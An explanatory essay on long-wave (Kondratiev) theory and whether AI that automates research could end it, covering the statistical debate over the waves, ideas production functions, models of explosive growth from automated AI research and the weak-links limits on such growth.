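# Would AI that automates invention end the long waves of economic growth?

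## The long-wave model and what it would mean to break it

A long wave, or Kondratiev wave, is a proposed cycle in economic growth that lasts roughly 40 to 60 years, with an upswing and a downswing of two or three decades each. Most modern versions of the theory tie every wave to a technological revolution, meaning a cluster of related technologies, industries and infrastructure that transforms the whole economy. Examples include the cluster of steam power and railways and the later one of oil, cars and mass production. Each revolution brings a surge of growth, then matures and runs out of potential, and a new one takes its place. The economist Carlota Perez counts five since 1771, the latest being the computer revolution.

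Artificial intelligence (AI) is an awkward case for the theory because people did the inventing in all five revolutions. AI systems that carried out research themselves might start the next revolution before the present one had faded, or keep a single revolution going indefinitely. Whether either outcome would count as the end of the long waves depends on what exactly the theory claims, and many economists doubt that the waves exist.

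### From price series to technological revolutions

The Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev (often spelt Kondratieff) set out the idea of long waves in the 1920s. He collected 25 series on prices, wages, interest rates, trade and industrial output in England, France, the United States, Germany and the world as a whole. *Are Long Waves 50 Years?* (Hecht, 2023) describes how Kondratiev fitted a smooth trend curve to a series, subtracted it, and took nine-year moving averages of the remainder so that ordinary business cycles would largely cancel out. The result rose and fell about every fifty years. *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics* (Korotayev and Tsirel, 2010) reproduces his dates for the upswings: about 1790 to 1810–17, 1844–51 to 1870–75, and 1890–96 to 1914–20. In the output series, a downswing meant slower growth, and production seldom fell for more than a year or two.

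Kondratiev explained the long waves by the slow rhythm of capital investment and insisted that their causes lay inside capitalism. He saw wars, gold discoveries and inventions as products of the economic conditions that the long wave created. His finding that capitalism kept renewing itself was unwelcome in the Soviet Union, where Marxists expected it to collapse. Stalin's government imprisoned him in 1930 and executed him in 1938. He also observed that important inventions cluster during a downswing, but that businesses apply them on a large scale only when the next upswing begins. This observation outlasted his explanation, and *The Sixth K-Wave in the Light of Cybernetic Revolution, and Global Aging* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, 2023) treats it as the starting point for all later long-wave theory.

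Joseph Schumpeter attributed the long waves to innovation. In *Business Cycles* (1939) he argued that entrepreneurs, using bank credit, introduce new products and methods in clusters, that their investment lifts the whole economy, and that growth slows once the innovations have spread. He thought more important clusters produced longer cycles. He identified three long waves, the first from 1787 to 1842 (the Industrial Revolution), the second from 1843 to 1897 (the railways) and a third that began in 1898, with shorter business cycles running on top of them. To illustrate the idea, he added three sine curves with periods of about 3, 9 and 57 years. As Hecht points out, Schumpeter never measured how closely the sum matched any real series.

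Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, objected to that in a 1940 review. He agreed that individual industries start slowly, expand quickly and then level off, a path economists now call an S-curve. But he did not think Schumpeter had shown that whole economies move in fifty-year cycles, or that great innovations arrive in bunches.

Perez, who has published on the subject since 1983, kept the clusters but dropped the cycle in output. In *Technological Revolutions*, Perez and Murray Leach (2022) describe each revolution as a combination of a cheap and plentiful input, a new infrastructure that widens markets, and a set of related products and production methods. For mass production, the input was oil, the infrastructure was roads, airports and universal electricity supply, and the products included cars, tractors, refrigerators and synthetic materials. As firms learn to make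 the most of the new technologies, they develop a shared common sense about best practice, which Perez calls a techno-economic paradigm. In the age of mass production, it meant standard products, very large volumes, hierarchical companies and a suburban way of life that gave people room for the goods.

A revolution then spreads through the economy in a regular order. During installation, finance leads. Investors pour money into the new technology, old industries and skills lose their value, inequality widens, and a bubble forms and bursts. The recession after the crash is the turning point, when governments under political pressure rewrite rules and institutions. If they succeed, deployment follows, a "golden age" in which producing firms take the lead from finance and the benefits reach far more people. Maturity comes last, when the leading industries stagnate.

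| Start | Revolution | Bubble during installation | Turning point | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Industrial Revolution | Canal mania | 1797–1801 | Great British leap |
| 1829 | Steam and railways | Railway mania | 1848–50 | Victorian boom |
| 1875 | Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | London-financed building in Argentina, Australia and the United States | 1890–95 | Belle Époque in Europe, Progressive Era in the United States |
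| 1908 | Oil, the car and mass production | Roaring twenties | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the United States | Post-war golden age |
| 1971 | Information and telecommunications | Internet mania, then housing and finance | 2000–03, then 2008 onwards with no agreed end | Still a hope in 2022 |

Perez dates each wave from when its new technologies first appear, while most long-wave economists date it from when growth picks up. That is why her starting dates for two technological revolutions, 1875 and 1971, fall close to the years in which other authors see a downswing begin.

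The theory has to explain why technological revolutions run down, and American Affairs' *Will AI Generate a New Schumpeterian Growth Wave?*, an essay from an investor's point of view, gives several reasons. A paradigm rests on an input that is cheap at first and on a way of running companies that gives early adopters an advantage. Both benefits fade with use. By the 1970s firms across the rich world had adopted the assembly line, so it no longer gave any of them an advantage. Most households that could afford the products had them, workers were rebelling against the monotony, and the oil exporters had organised to raise their share of the income. For the computer age, the essay notes that smartphone sales peaked in 2018, the cost per transistor stopped falling steadily after 2014, and a new chip factory costs about $18 billion. These are signs of age in particular markets. They do not show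 that computing as a whole is exhausted, and AI runs on the same chips.

As long as the old paradigm pays well, investors and engineers have little reason to leave it. Once it stops paying, money and talent move to technologies that have been developing in niches, and a new installation period begins. Perez and Murray Leach go further, arguing that a revolution comes together and breaks through only when the previous one has exhausted its potential.

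### Whether the waves exist

Few researchers dispute that prices moved in long swings before the Second World War. The pattern disappeared afterwards. The debate is about whether output, which is what matters for growth, also moves in long swings. Most of the arguments rely on spectral analysis, which breaks a series down into regular cycles of different lengths and measures how much of the variation each one accounts for. A cycle counts as real if it is stronger than random fluctuations would produce.

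In an early test, *A Spectral Analysis of the Kondratieff-Cycle* (van Ewijk, 1982) found a long cycle in prices but none in real quantities for Britain, France, Germany and the United States. The statistician Rainer Metz reported long waves in European and world production in 1992, but withdrew the finding in later work.

The most direct evidence for long waves comes from Korotayev and Tsirel, who studied the annual growth of world GDP (the total value of goods and services produced) from 1871 to 2007. In the unaltered figures they found a cycle of 52 or 53 years, but it accounted for only about 5% of the variation and was statistically indistinguishable from noise. Smoothing out the two world wars did not change this. They then replaced every value from 1914 to 1946 with a constant, which brought the cycle to a significance level of 6–7%, just short of the usual 5% threshold. Finally, they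 treated a second cycle, of about 17 years, as an overtone of the first, since three of them fit almost exactly into one long wave. Together the two cycles reached a significance level between 4% and 5%, so chance alone would produce a result this strong less than one time in twenty.

This support is weak. The replaced years make up nearly a quarter of the series and include the Great Depression, which a theory of long downswings ought to explain. The whole record covers fewer than three cycles. The overtone might also be a separate cycle in building and infrastructure that Kuznets described in 1930, although Korotayev and Tsirel reply that if the ratio were exactly three to one, the difference would be only a matter of names. In their favour, they got much the same result with two different constants in place of the missing years. In a simpler comparison, average world growth was also higher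 in each upswing (2.6% a year in 1895–1913, 4.8% in 1947–73 and 3.5% in 1992–2007) than in the downswings next to it (1.5% in 1914–46 and 3.1% in 1974–91). But long-wave researchers chose those dates knowing much of this history, which makes such a contrast easier to find.

Preparing data for analysis can create false cycles. Eugen Slutsky, who worked under Kondratiev in Moscow, proved that a moving average of random numbers can rise and fall in regular waves. Kufenko (2016), in *Spurious Periodicities in Cliometric Series*, explains that smoothing exaggerates long cycles, while working with year-to-year changes exaggerates short ones. Kufenko also reports that when Metz (2011), in *Do Kondratieff waves exist?*, repeated Kondratiev's own procedure, the cycle came out at 37 years. Metz connected the apparent long waves with shocks and sudden breaks in the trend, which were common in the twentieth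 century.

In 2023 two economists reanalysed Kondratiev's original data with newer methods and reached opposite conclusions. Hecht used a model that estimates the trend and several cycles together, so the trend doesn't have to be removed first, and found a cycle of about fifty years in Kondratiev's series and in long British records from the Bank of England. Focacci (2023), in *A Wavelet Investigation of Periodic Long Swings in the Economy*, used wavelets, which allow a cycle to strengthen, weaken or shift over time, and found no coherent fifty-year period in most of Kondratiev's data, apart from some of the price series. GDP per person didn't show one in any of ten countries either, even though the British figures go back to 1252 and the French to 1280. Yet *Wavelet Estimation of Kondratieff Waves*, a study sympathetic to the theory, applied wavelets to wholesale prices and world GDP and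 concluded that the method was well suited to tracing long waves.

More data would help, but it will accumulate slowly. Focacci lists recommendations for how many repetitions a valid test needs, ranging from three to ten. Counting from 1771, ten fifty-year cycles would end in 2271. *Cliometrics of Economic Cycles in France* argues that spectral analysis can neither prove nor refute such cycles. Most mainstream economists do not believe in them, as Grinin and colleagues acknowledge.

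Even a real wave in world GDP may not be a wave of invention. Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina (2020), in *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics*, found that rich countries used to generate the pattern, but developing countries now do. Poorer countries can grow quickly by adopting technology that already exists, so an upswing driven by such growth would be weak evidence that the technological frontier was moving faster.

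### Four claims that can fail separately

Perez and Murray Leach are not much troubled by the statistics. They regard the rival ways of dividing up industrial history as theoretical frameworks, each built for its own question, and think it impossible to judge them correct or incorrect. The difficulty with this position is that if no event could contradict the framework, AI could not break it either. The question only has an answer once the framework comes apart into claims that events could contradict:

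1. Every technological revolution exhausts its potential.
2. The next revolution takes off only when the last one is spent.
3. The rhythm is about half a century.
4. Average growth does not keep rising from wave to wave.

The historical record already fits the long-wave model imperfectly. In Perez's chart, the deployment of steel and electricity overlaps with the installation of mass production by more than a decade. When the first cheap cars appeared in 1908, Europe was still in the Belle Époque and Kondratiev's third upswing had years to run. So at least one of the five revolutions began before the previous one had ended.

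The timing of the waves is also irregular. Perez's starting dates are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years apart. These gaps average exactly 50 years, but they vary too much for anyone to predict the next starting date to within a decade or two. By late 2026, the computer revolution was 55 years old.

In the record that Korotayev and Tsirel compiled, world economic growth rose sharply once, between the wave of 1895–1946 and the wave of 1947–91. Weighted by the length of each phase, it averaged about 1.9% a year in the first wave and 4.1% in the second. Growth was faster even in the second wave's downswing than in the first wave's upswing. The increase overstates any change in the pace of technology, because two world wars and a depression held the first figure down and rapid population growth pushed the second up. The upswing after 1991 was slower than the one after 1946, so the record is still consistent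 with the claim that growth does not *keep* rising.

If there are no long waves in output, the claim about rhythm fails, and AI could not arrive early or late because there would be no timetable. The other three claims are less affected. Historians can check whether technologies exhaust themselves, and whether successors emerge only after that happens, by studying individual industries. This does not require a cycle in GDP, and Perez argues on this basis. The claim about average growth can be tested with growth figures alone. The remaining question is whether AI would keep technologies from exhausting themselves, let technological revolutions overlap, or push growth outside its historical range.

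If the existence of a fifty-year wave cannot be settled with 137 years of world data, then the absence of a downswing in the 2030s or 2040s could not show that AI had ended the wave. Evidence for that would have to come from the research process itself or from growth rates far higher than in any earlier period.

### Five things AI might do

People who predict that AI will "break the cycle" often have quite different futures in mind.

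| Outcome | What would happen | Claims it would break |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary wave | AI lifts growth for a few decades, matures, and gives way to something else | None |
| A shorter wave | The same sequence takes perhaps twenty or thirty years | The half-century rhythm |
| Overlapping waves | New revolutions take off while earlier ones are still expanding | The rule that a revolution waits for the last to be spent; the rhythm also blurs |
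| A step to faster steady growth | Growth moves to a higher rate and stays there | Either exhaustion, or both the waiting rule and the rhythm |
| Explosive growth | The growth rate itself keeps rising | The absence of a rising trend, and exhaustion for as long as it lasts |

Many writers in the long-wave tradition expect AI to bring another ordinary wave. An article in American Affairs describes AI as the most likely general-purpose technology (one that most sectors use and that prompts further inventions) of a coming sixth wave, and Grinin and colleagues cite forecasts that such a wave will begin in the 2020s or 2030s. Others in the tradition disagree. Perez, for example, argues that AI belongs to the computer revolution, and some of the tradition's long-run histories describe the waves coming to an end.

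A step to faster steady growth is the hardest outcome to classify. Suppose the world economy moved from 3% to 6% growth a year and stayed there for a century. Growth would have risen once and then stopped rising, much as it did in the middle of the twentieth century, so this would strain the model's claim about average growth but not refute it. The steadiness would be a greater departure from the model. Either AI's boost to growth would have to never fade, or new revolutions would have to follow so closely that each one's rise offset the previous one's decline.

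In explosive growth, each doubling of the economy takes less time than the one before, whereas at a steady 3% a year every doubling takes about 23 years. No physical process can keep accelerating like that forever. If the explosion ended at some material limit, output would look like one enormous S-curve over a long enough period. The exhaustion claim would then be true, but on too large a scale to help anyone planning by the old waves.

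### Putting a number on exhaustion

Growth economists have a compact way to describe the depletion that long-wave theorists have in mind. They call it an ideas production function, an equation for how quickly new ideas appear:

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually gauge by the economy's productivity, and R is research effort. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the stock grows. If β is zero, a constant research effort can sustain the same growth rate forever. If β is 1, doubling the stock of ideas halves the growth rate that a given research effort produces. If β is 3, doubling the stock cuts that growth rate to an eighth.

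With a positive β and a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore dwindles. To hold growth steady, R has to rise β times as fast as A, which offsets the shrinking factor A^(−β). If β is 3, sustaining productivity growth of 1.5% a year requires research effort to grow by 4.5% a year indefinitely.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this decline in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth of an industry, a product or the whole economy by the research effort behind it, and found that the ratio was falling nearly everywhere they looked. By the 2010s, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity across the American economy was halving about every 13 years, and growth continued only because the country kept adding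 researchers. Drug research shows a similar trend. Spending on it rose by about 250% between 2000 and 2018, while the rate of new approvals hardly changed, according to American Affairs.

These findings support the exhaustion claim but fit the rest of the long-wave model less well. The equation describes a smooth decline, without waves. The American figures, which start in the 1930s, show research productivity still falling through the birth of the computer revolution. A follower of Perez would have expected it to rise then, because each revolution opens a new field of easy discoveries. If computing did replenish the supply of ideas, the effect was too small to offset the general decline.

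During the period that Bloom and his co-authors studied, research effort (R) meant mostly people, and a country can add researchers only as fast as it can educate them and spare them from other work. AI that does research would let R grow faster, because the number of computers grows much faster than the number of scientists. Better ideas can also lead to better computers, so increases in A would begin to produce further increases in A.

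## A growth model in which automated research makes growth explode

The idea that research could feed on its own results dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes the passage and spells out a step Good left implicit, which is that each new system must in turn build a more capable successor.

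Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, in which case better machines could still produce ever smaller gains. The outcome depends on whether the machines' research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. Growth economists already had an equation for that difficulty, the ideas production function, and since 2017 they have used it to work out under what conditions Good would be right. Their models are the strongest formal case that AI could end the long waves.

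### Machines in the ideas production function

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones treated AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation. They divided research into many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and asked how growth changes as the machines' share rises.

Suppose that AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. A fixed number of scientists then concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, so the number of scientists per task grows exponentially. This has the same effect as if the scientific workforce kept growing, and the economy settles at a higher but steady growth rate.

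Automating every research task has a more drastic effect, because the number of people no longer limits the supply of ideas. New ideas raise output, higher output funds more machines, and those machines produce more ideas. If β, the rate at which ideas become harder to find, is below 1, this loop makes income infinite within a finite time. Aghion and his co-authors call this a Type II explosion. Automating all production of goods and services while people still do the research leads to a milder Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but is finite on any given date.

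Aghion and colleagues also showed that partial automation can cause a Type II explosion if machine tasks can substitute for human tasks fairly easily. In one of their examples, machines perform half the tasks in production and half the tasks in research, and β is 0.5. Growth then explodes if a 1% improvement in technology raises output by more than 0.5%. The economist Philip Trammell later found and fixed a mistake in the published proof, and the result still holds. But partial automation does not lead to an explosion if some human tasks are weak links, so hard to replace that they limit output however fast the other tasks improve.

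### One technology that improves itself

A model with a single technology shows how the explosion works. Let S be the quality of AI software, and let AI perform a fraction f of the tasks in software research. Keep the number of human researchers and the stock of computers fixed. Research effort then grows in proportion to S^f. If AI performs half the tasks and becomes four times as productive, for example, total research effort doubles. Putting this into the ideas production function gives

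dS/dt = S^(1−β+f)

where dS/dt is the speed at which S increases. The exponent combines two opposing forces, since β slows progress as the easy ideas run out and f speeds it up as the software gets better at research. Growth accelerates whenever f is larger than β. With full automation (f = 1), the result depends entirely on β. The table assumes that the first doubling of S takes a year.

| β | Equation | Time taken by successive doublings | Path of S |
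|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | dS/dt = 1 | 1, 2, 4, 8 years | Linear growth |
| 1 | dS/dt = S | 1, 1, 1, 1 year | Exponential growth |
| 0.5 | dS/dt = S^1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 months | Infinity in finite time |

In the last row, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. An endless series of doublings would therefore take three years and five months in total, because the shrinking intervals have a finite sum, just as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one.

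Ideas keep getting harder to find in all three rows, even the explosive one. Growth accelerates there because research effort increases faster than the difficulty. The model includes the depletion of ideas that long-wave theorists describe, but in the model this depletion does not necessarily slow growth.

The infinity is a feature of the equation, not a forecast. After ten doublings, S has risen about a thousandfold and only 39 days remain before the critical date. The rest of the rise to infinity would have to happen in those 39 days, and some factor the equation omits would dominate long before the end. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Exponential equations have a similar defect. They describe the early growth of an animal population well but fail once the food runs out. An equation that reaches infinity can also be accurate over a limited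 range, and if S rises a thousandfold within that range, the economic consequences could be enormous.

### Loops between software, hardware and the economy

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model software research, hardware research, research on all other technology, and the production of ordinary goods and services. In their model, progress in one research sector raises productivity in the others, and economic output pays for further research.

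The amount of work that AI can do, or AI labour for short, depends on the quality of the software, the quality of the chips and the number of chips that people buy. A 1% improvement in any of these adds about 1% to AI labour. To see whether growth explodes, suppose that AI labour rises by 1% and follow the effects through the economy:

- In software research, AI performs a fraction f_S of the tasks, so research effort rises by f_S per cent. Because ideas get harder to find, software quality eventually rises by f_S/β_S per cent.
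- Hardware quality rises by f_H/β_H per cent for the same reason.
- Other technology improves by f_A/β_A per cent, which raises output. Some of the extra output goes into new buildings and equipment, which raise output again. The total increase is f_A/((1−α)β_A) per cent, where 1−α is labour's share of national income.
- In ordinary production, AI performs a fraction f_Y of the work, and output rises by f_Y per cent once investment has caught up.

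Higher output then pays for more chips. All four effects therefore return to AI labour, and their sizes can simply be added. If the original 1% leads to a further increase of more than 1%, each round is larger than the last and growth is explosive:

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Better chips make automated software researchers more productive, and better software does the same for chip designers. Several weak feedback loops can add up to a strong one, so no sector has to sustain an explosion by itself. The model of Aghion and his co-authors corresponds to the last term, with a single kind of research and a single kind of machine.

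How much automation this takes depends on β. Davidson and his co-authors use values of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the rest of the economy, with a labour share near 0.6. The four terms in the condition are then f_Y, f_S, 5f_H and 0.54f_A. If AI automates the same fraction f of tasks in each chosen sector and none elsewhere, the thresholds for f are as follows.

| Where AI automates tasks | Left-hand side | Share needed for explosive growth |
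|---|---|---|
| All research and all production | 7.54f | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software research only | f | 100% is exactly on the boundary |
| Research outside computing only | 0.54f | Impossible |

The low thresholds come almost entirely from hardware, which accounts for 5 of the 7.54 points in the first row because its β is just 0.2. At that value, doubling the quality of chips makes further progress only about 15% harder. In research outside computing, a doubling makes further progress nearly nine times harder, and even complete automation cannot make up for that.

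The hardware figure comes from Bloom and his co-authors. It is consistent with the 18-fold rise in research effort that they found in chipmaking since the early 1970s. Chips went through about 21 doublings in that time, and a small loss of research productivity at each one compounds to a factor of 18.

The condition determines only whether the growth rate rises, and it can rise very slowly. An economy just above the 20% threshold might grow for decades before anyone noticed the acceleration, so the threshold could be that low even though chip designers have relied on software for decades. The further the left-hand side exceeds 1, the sooner an explosion becomes visible.

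Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how quickly growth would explode, with parameters matched to recent trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI performs all of software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. The model reached infinity within six years. With the values above, the left-hand side comes to 1.33, of which software contributes 1, hardware 0.25, ordinary production 0.05 and other research 0.03. Fully automating software research alone would therefore give steady exponential growth, and the 5% automation elsewhere makes it explosive, mainly through its effect on hardware research.

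The simulation's six-year figure assumes that software research is fully automated, that every β stays constant as technology improves, and that human tasks do not act as weak links. In a separate analysis that includes weak links, an explosion can still occur if automation advances fast enough.

### How well economists know β

The figure for software is the least certain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), reviews the evidence. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They also include Davidson and Korinek, from the team that built the network model, so the review is not a fully independent check. The main estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared progress in three subfields of AI research with the number of people publishing papers in each.

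Ho and Whitfill estimated the return to research effort, r, which corresponds to 1/β_S in the condition above. If r is greater than 1, full automation of software research is enough to make progress accelerate. Their central estimates for three subfields ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, equivalent to a β_S between about 0.5 and 0.8. These figures suggest that Davidson and his co-authors were cautious in setting β_S near 1. But the 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 90% probability, run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, so in those subfields progress could fade even after full automation.

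The simulated explosion would still occur if β_S were somewhat higher, because the left-hand side of the condition stays above 1 as long as β_S is below about 1.5, which corresponds to an r above 0.67. Only one of the three intervals for r extends below 0.67. The hardware estimate is a greater weakness, because it reflects half a century of extraordinarily fast improvement in chips, and the fall in the cost per transistor has since faltered. Bloom and his co-authors also measured research effort by spending, which covers equipment as well as people, and Chan and colleagues note that the return to labour alone is lower. If β_H were 1 instead of 0.2, the threshold for automation across the whole economy would rise from 13% to 28%, and hardware research would have no advantage over software research.

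Chan and his co-authors also calculated how fast software would improve after full automation if nothing else slowed it. Software improvements now double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. Using the average of the three central estimates, they found that each doubling would take 76% as long as the previous one. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

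An initial jump in research effort could come on top of this. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) a day, and in one benchmark of AI research, models used about 500,000 on tasks lasting up to a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The calculation assumes that a system as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's systems do. It also doesn't account for millions of researchers duplicating each other's work or waiting for each other's results.

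The estimates of r may be too high. They come from years in which AI companies were also buying far more computing power, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from larger computers. Some inventions, including the transformer, the design behind modern language models, also bring much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing power to exploit them. Capability would then stop rising until someone built more computers, however many algorithms the automated researchers invented.

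Other considerations suggest a higher r. Most estimates leave out improvements after a model's initial training, such as better use of tools. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of researchers, although no number of mediocre scientists may be able to replace a brilliant one. These biases are hard to weigh against each other. Economists have also tested the equation only on technologies that grew by a few per cent a year.

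Research also requires experiments, which need computing power. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that an explosion through software alone is impossible. But if small experiments can predict what will work at full scale, computing power might not be a serious constraint. Nobody outside the leading companies has the data to settle this.

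Cunningham and his co-authors tried to measure how close AI had come to the threshold for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which its progress speeds up without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests on one scale. On their figures, a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the index. For this to bring about another 1% improvement, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1%, or about 15% per point.

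They then compared this 15% threshold with what AI researchers had experienced. Claude Opus 4.8, from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. If they were right, their productivity rose 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain, and Cunningham and his co-authors think that the engineers overestimated even the fourfold one. But they also believe that the gain per point is rising, so an average over 16 points may understate the effect of the latest models. The comparison leaves out the loop through the economy, in which revenue from AI pays for more computers, because that loop works more slowly.

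### Automating research or automating everything

Some economists think AI would raise growth mainly by taking over ordinary work rather than research. Workers are the one major input that an economy cannot manufacture, and AI that could do most jobs would remove that limit even if people still did all the research. This mechanism is central to *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a 2023 review of the arguments by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. They judged explosive growth plausible if AI could substitute broadly for human labour, but thought that high confidence was unwarranted.

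The explosion condition supports this objection for research outside computing, but not for hardware research. Its term for ordinary production, f_Y, is not divided by any β, because a known task does not get harder each time it is done. Automating all ordinary work therefore contributes 1 to the left-hand side, while automating all research outside computing contributes only 0.54. On the estimates above, AI that drives lorries and keeps accounts would do more for long-run growth than AI that discovers drugs and materials. But automating just a tenth of hardware research contributes 0.5, as much as automating half of all ordinary work.

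Even an explosion in software might barely affect the economy. Cunningham and his co-authors distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI systems improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in software needs only narrow capabilities, so AI could become superhuman at tasks with quick, clear tests of success, such as speeding up code, while improving slowly at work that lacks such tests. Aghion and colleagues similarly argued that unlimited machine intelligence might have only a modest direct effect on output if physical tasks remain essential. Its larger effect would come from inventing better ways to do those tasks.

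Long waves are supposed to appear in economic growth, so a software explosion confined to AI research would not end them. In the model of Davidson and his co-authors, software affects the wider economy through the fractions of hardware research, other research and production that AI automates. Their simulation sets these fractions at only 5%, but it assumes that better software is more useful in all of those sectors at once. The simulation would overstate growth if gains in software turned out to be narrow, even if every estimate of β were right.

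### Where an explosion would stop

None of these equations sets an upper limit on technology. A constant β makes each improvement harder to find, but another doubling is always possible. In the exhaustion that Perez describes, by contrast, a technology approaches its best possible performance and its markets fill up. The growth models leave this process out by design, so they cannot show that AI would prevent it. Chan and his co-authors, who take an explosion seriously, accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI reaches computational and physical limits, and say that nobody knows how far away those limits are.

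Aghion and his co-authors compare research to fishing for ideas in a pond. Human scientists have to learn more and more before they can add anything new, and an AI that could absorb far more of what is known might escape this burden. But if good ideas are running out, AI would be of limited help, because it "would not change what is in the pond".

They also describe a limit on growth from competition, in the spirit of Schumpeter. Suppose that every innovation needs an automated step followed by a human one, and that each innovation destroys the profits of its predecessor. If the automated step becomes almost instantaneous, new products replace each other so quickly that none earns anything for long. Companies would then have no reason to pay for the human step, and growth would slow down. This argument assumes that innovation still needs people, so it does not apply to complete automation.

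The standard equations assume that each small improvement immediately starts to produce the next. Ord points out that, in practice, a new AI system contributes to research only after a person or another system has designed, trained and deployed it. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each generation makes a finite improvement, so growth cannot reach infinity in that period, however large the improvements are.

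For progress to reach infinity, the generation time has to shrink towards zero. In a 1985 example from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they double in two years. The next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so after four years they have completed infinitely many doublings. Ord considers this highly unlikely. A system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but that improves only a small part of AI research. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. AI could shorten these times without bringing them close to zero.

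A floor on the generation time still allows very fast growth. Suppose each generation is 50% better than the last. With a new generation every six months, capability slightly more than doubles each year. If automation cuts the interval to a month, capability rises about 130-fold in a year. If the interval then stops shrinking, growth continues at that rate. During the transition, the growth rate rises, and an observer could easily mistake this for the approach to infinity. Ord warns that measurements over a limited period cannot distinguish the two.

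Ord then adds a ceiling on capability. Growth starts at the pace of human research, accelerates as AI shortens each generation, continues for a time at the much faster pace of machine research, and finally slows as the ceiling approaches. The whole path is one large S-curve, like that of a technological revolution in long-wave theory. Cunningham and his co-authors expect smaller "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the algorithms it is good at until it has little left to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

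If an explosion takes this form, exhaustion still comes, but perhaps within years instead of half a century. What happens next depends on what sets the ceiling. Ord's candidates include the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, a lack of training data, and the limits of intelligence itself. If silicon or neural networks set the ceiling, the AI researchers of the time might discover a different technology that could start a new S-curve, but there would be no room for one if the ceiling were the limits of intelligence.

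## The weak-links model, in which growth speeds up slowly

The simulation that reached infinity within six years left out weak links, which Aghion and colleagues had expected to matter. In 2017 they applied the economist William Baumol's idea of "cost disease" to AI. Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that a string quartet needs as many players as it ever did. As other industries become more productive, such work grows relatively expensive and takes up more of what people spend, so the parts of the economy that improve most slowly increasingly set its overall rate of growth. An economy with superb AI could suffer from this too, because its growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

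Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti later tried to measure this drag in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They fitted a weak-links model to American data from 1950 onwards and then ran it forward. In their simulations AI makes growth accelerate, and in some of them growth explodes, but this takes decades. Their estimates changed over several drafts before they issued the working paper in November 2026.

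### What unlimited software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti divide production into many tasks, all of them essential. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Doing more of one task makes up poorly for doing too little of another. For example, faulty rubber seals destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and better engines would not have saved it.

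The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one task can stand in for another. If Yᵢ is the amount of task i, total output is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, output cannot exceed what the scarcest task allows. When σ = 0.5, the formula works like adding up the time taken by each leg of a journey. If a 100-minute journey includes two minutes in a lift, an infinitely fast lift cuts the journey to 98 minutes and raises the average speed by about 2%.

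Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If AI supplied unlimited software, the economy would get a one-time gain of about 2%. More generally, making a set of tasks infinitely productive multiplies output by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where s is the tasks' share of GDP and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti applied this formula to cognitive work, which they estimated at a third of GDP.

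| Elasticity σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

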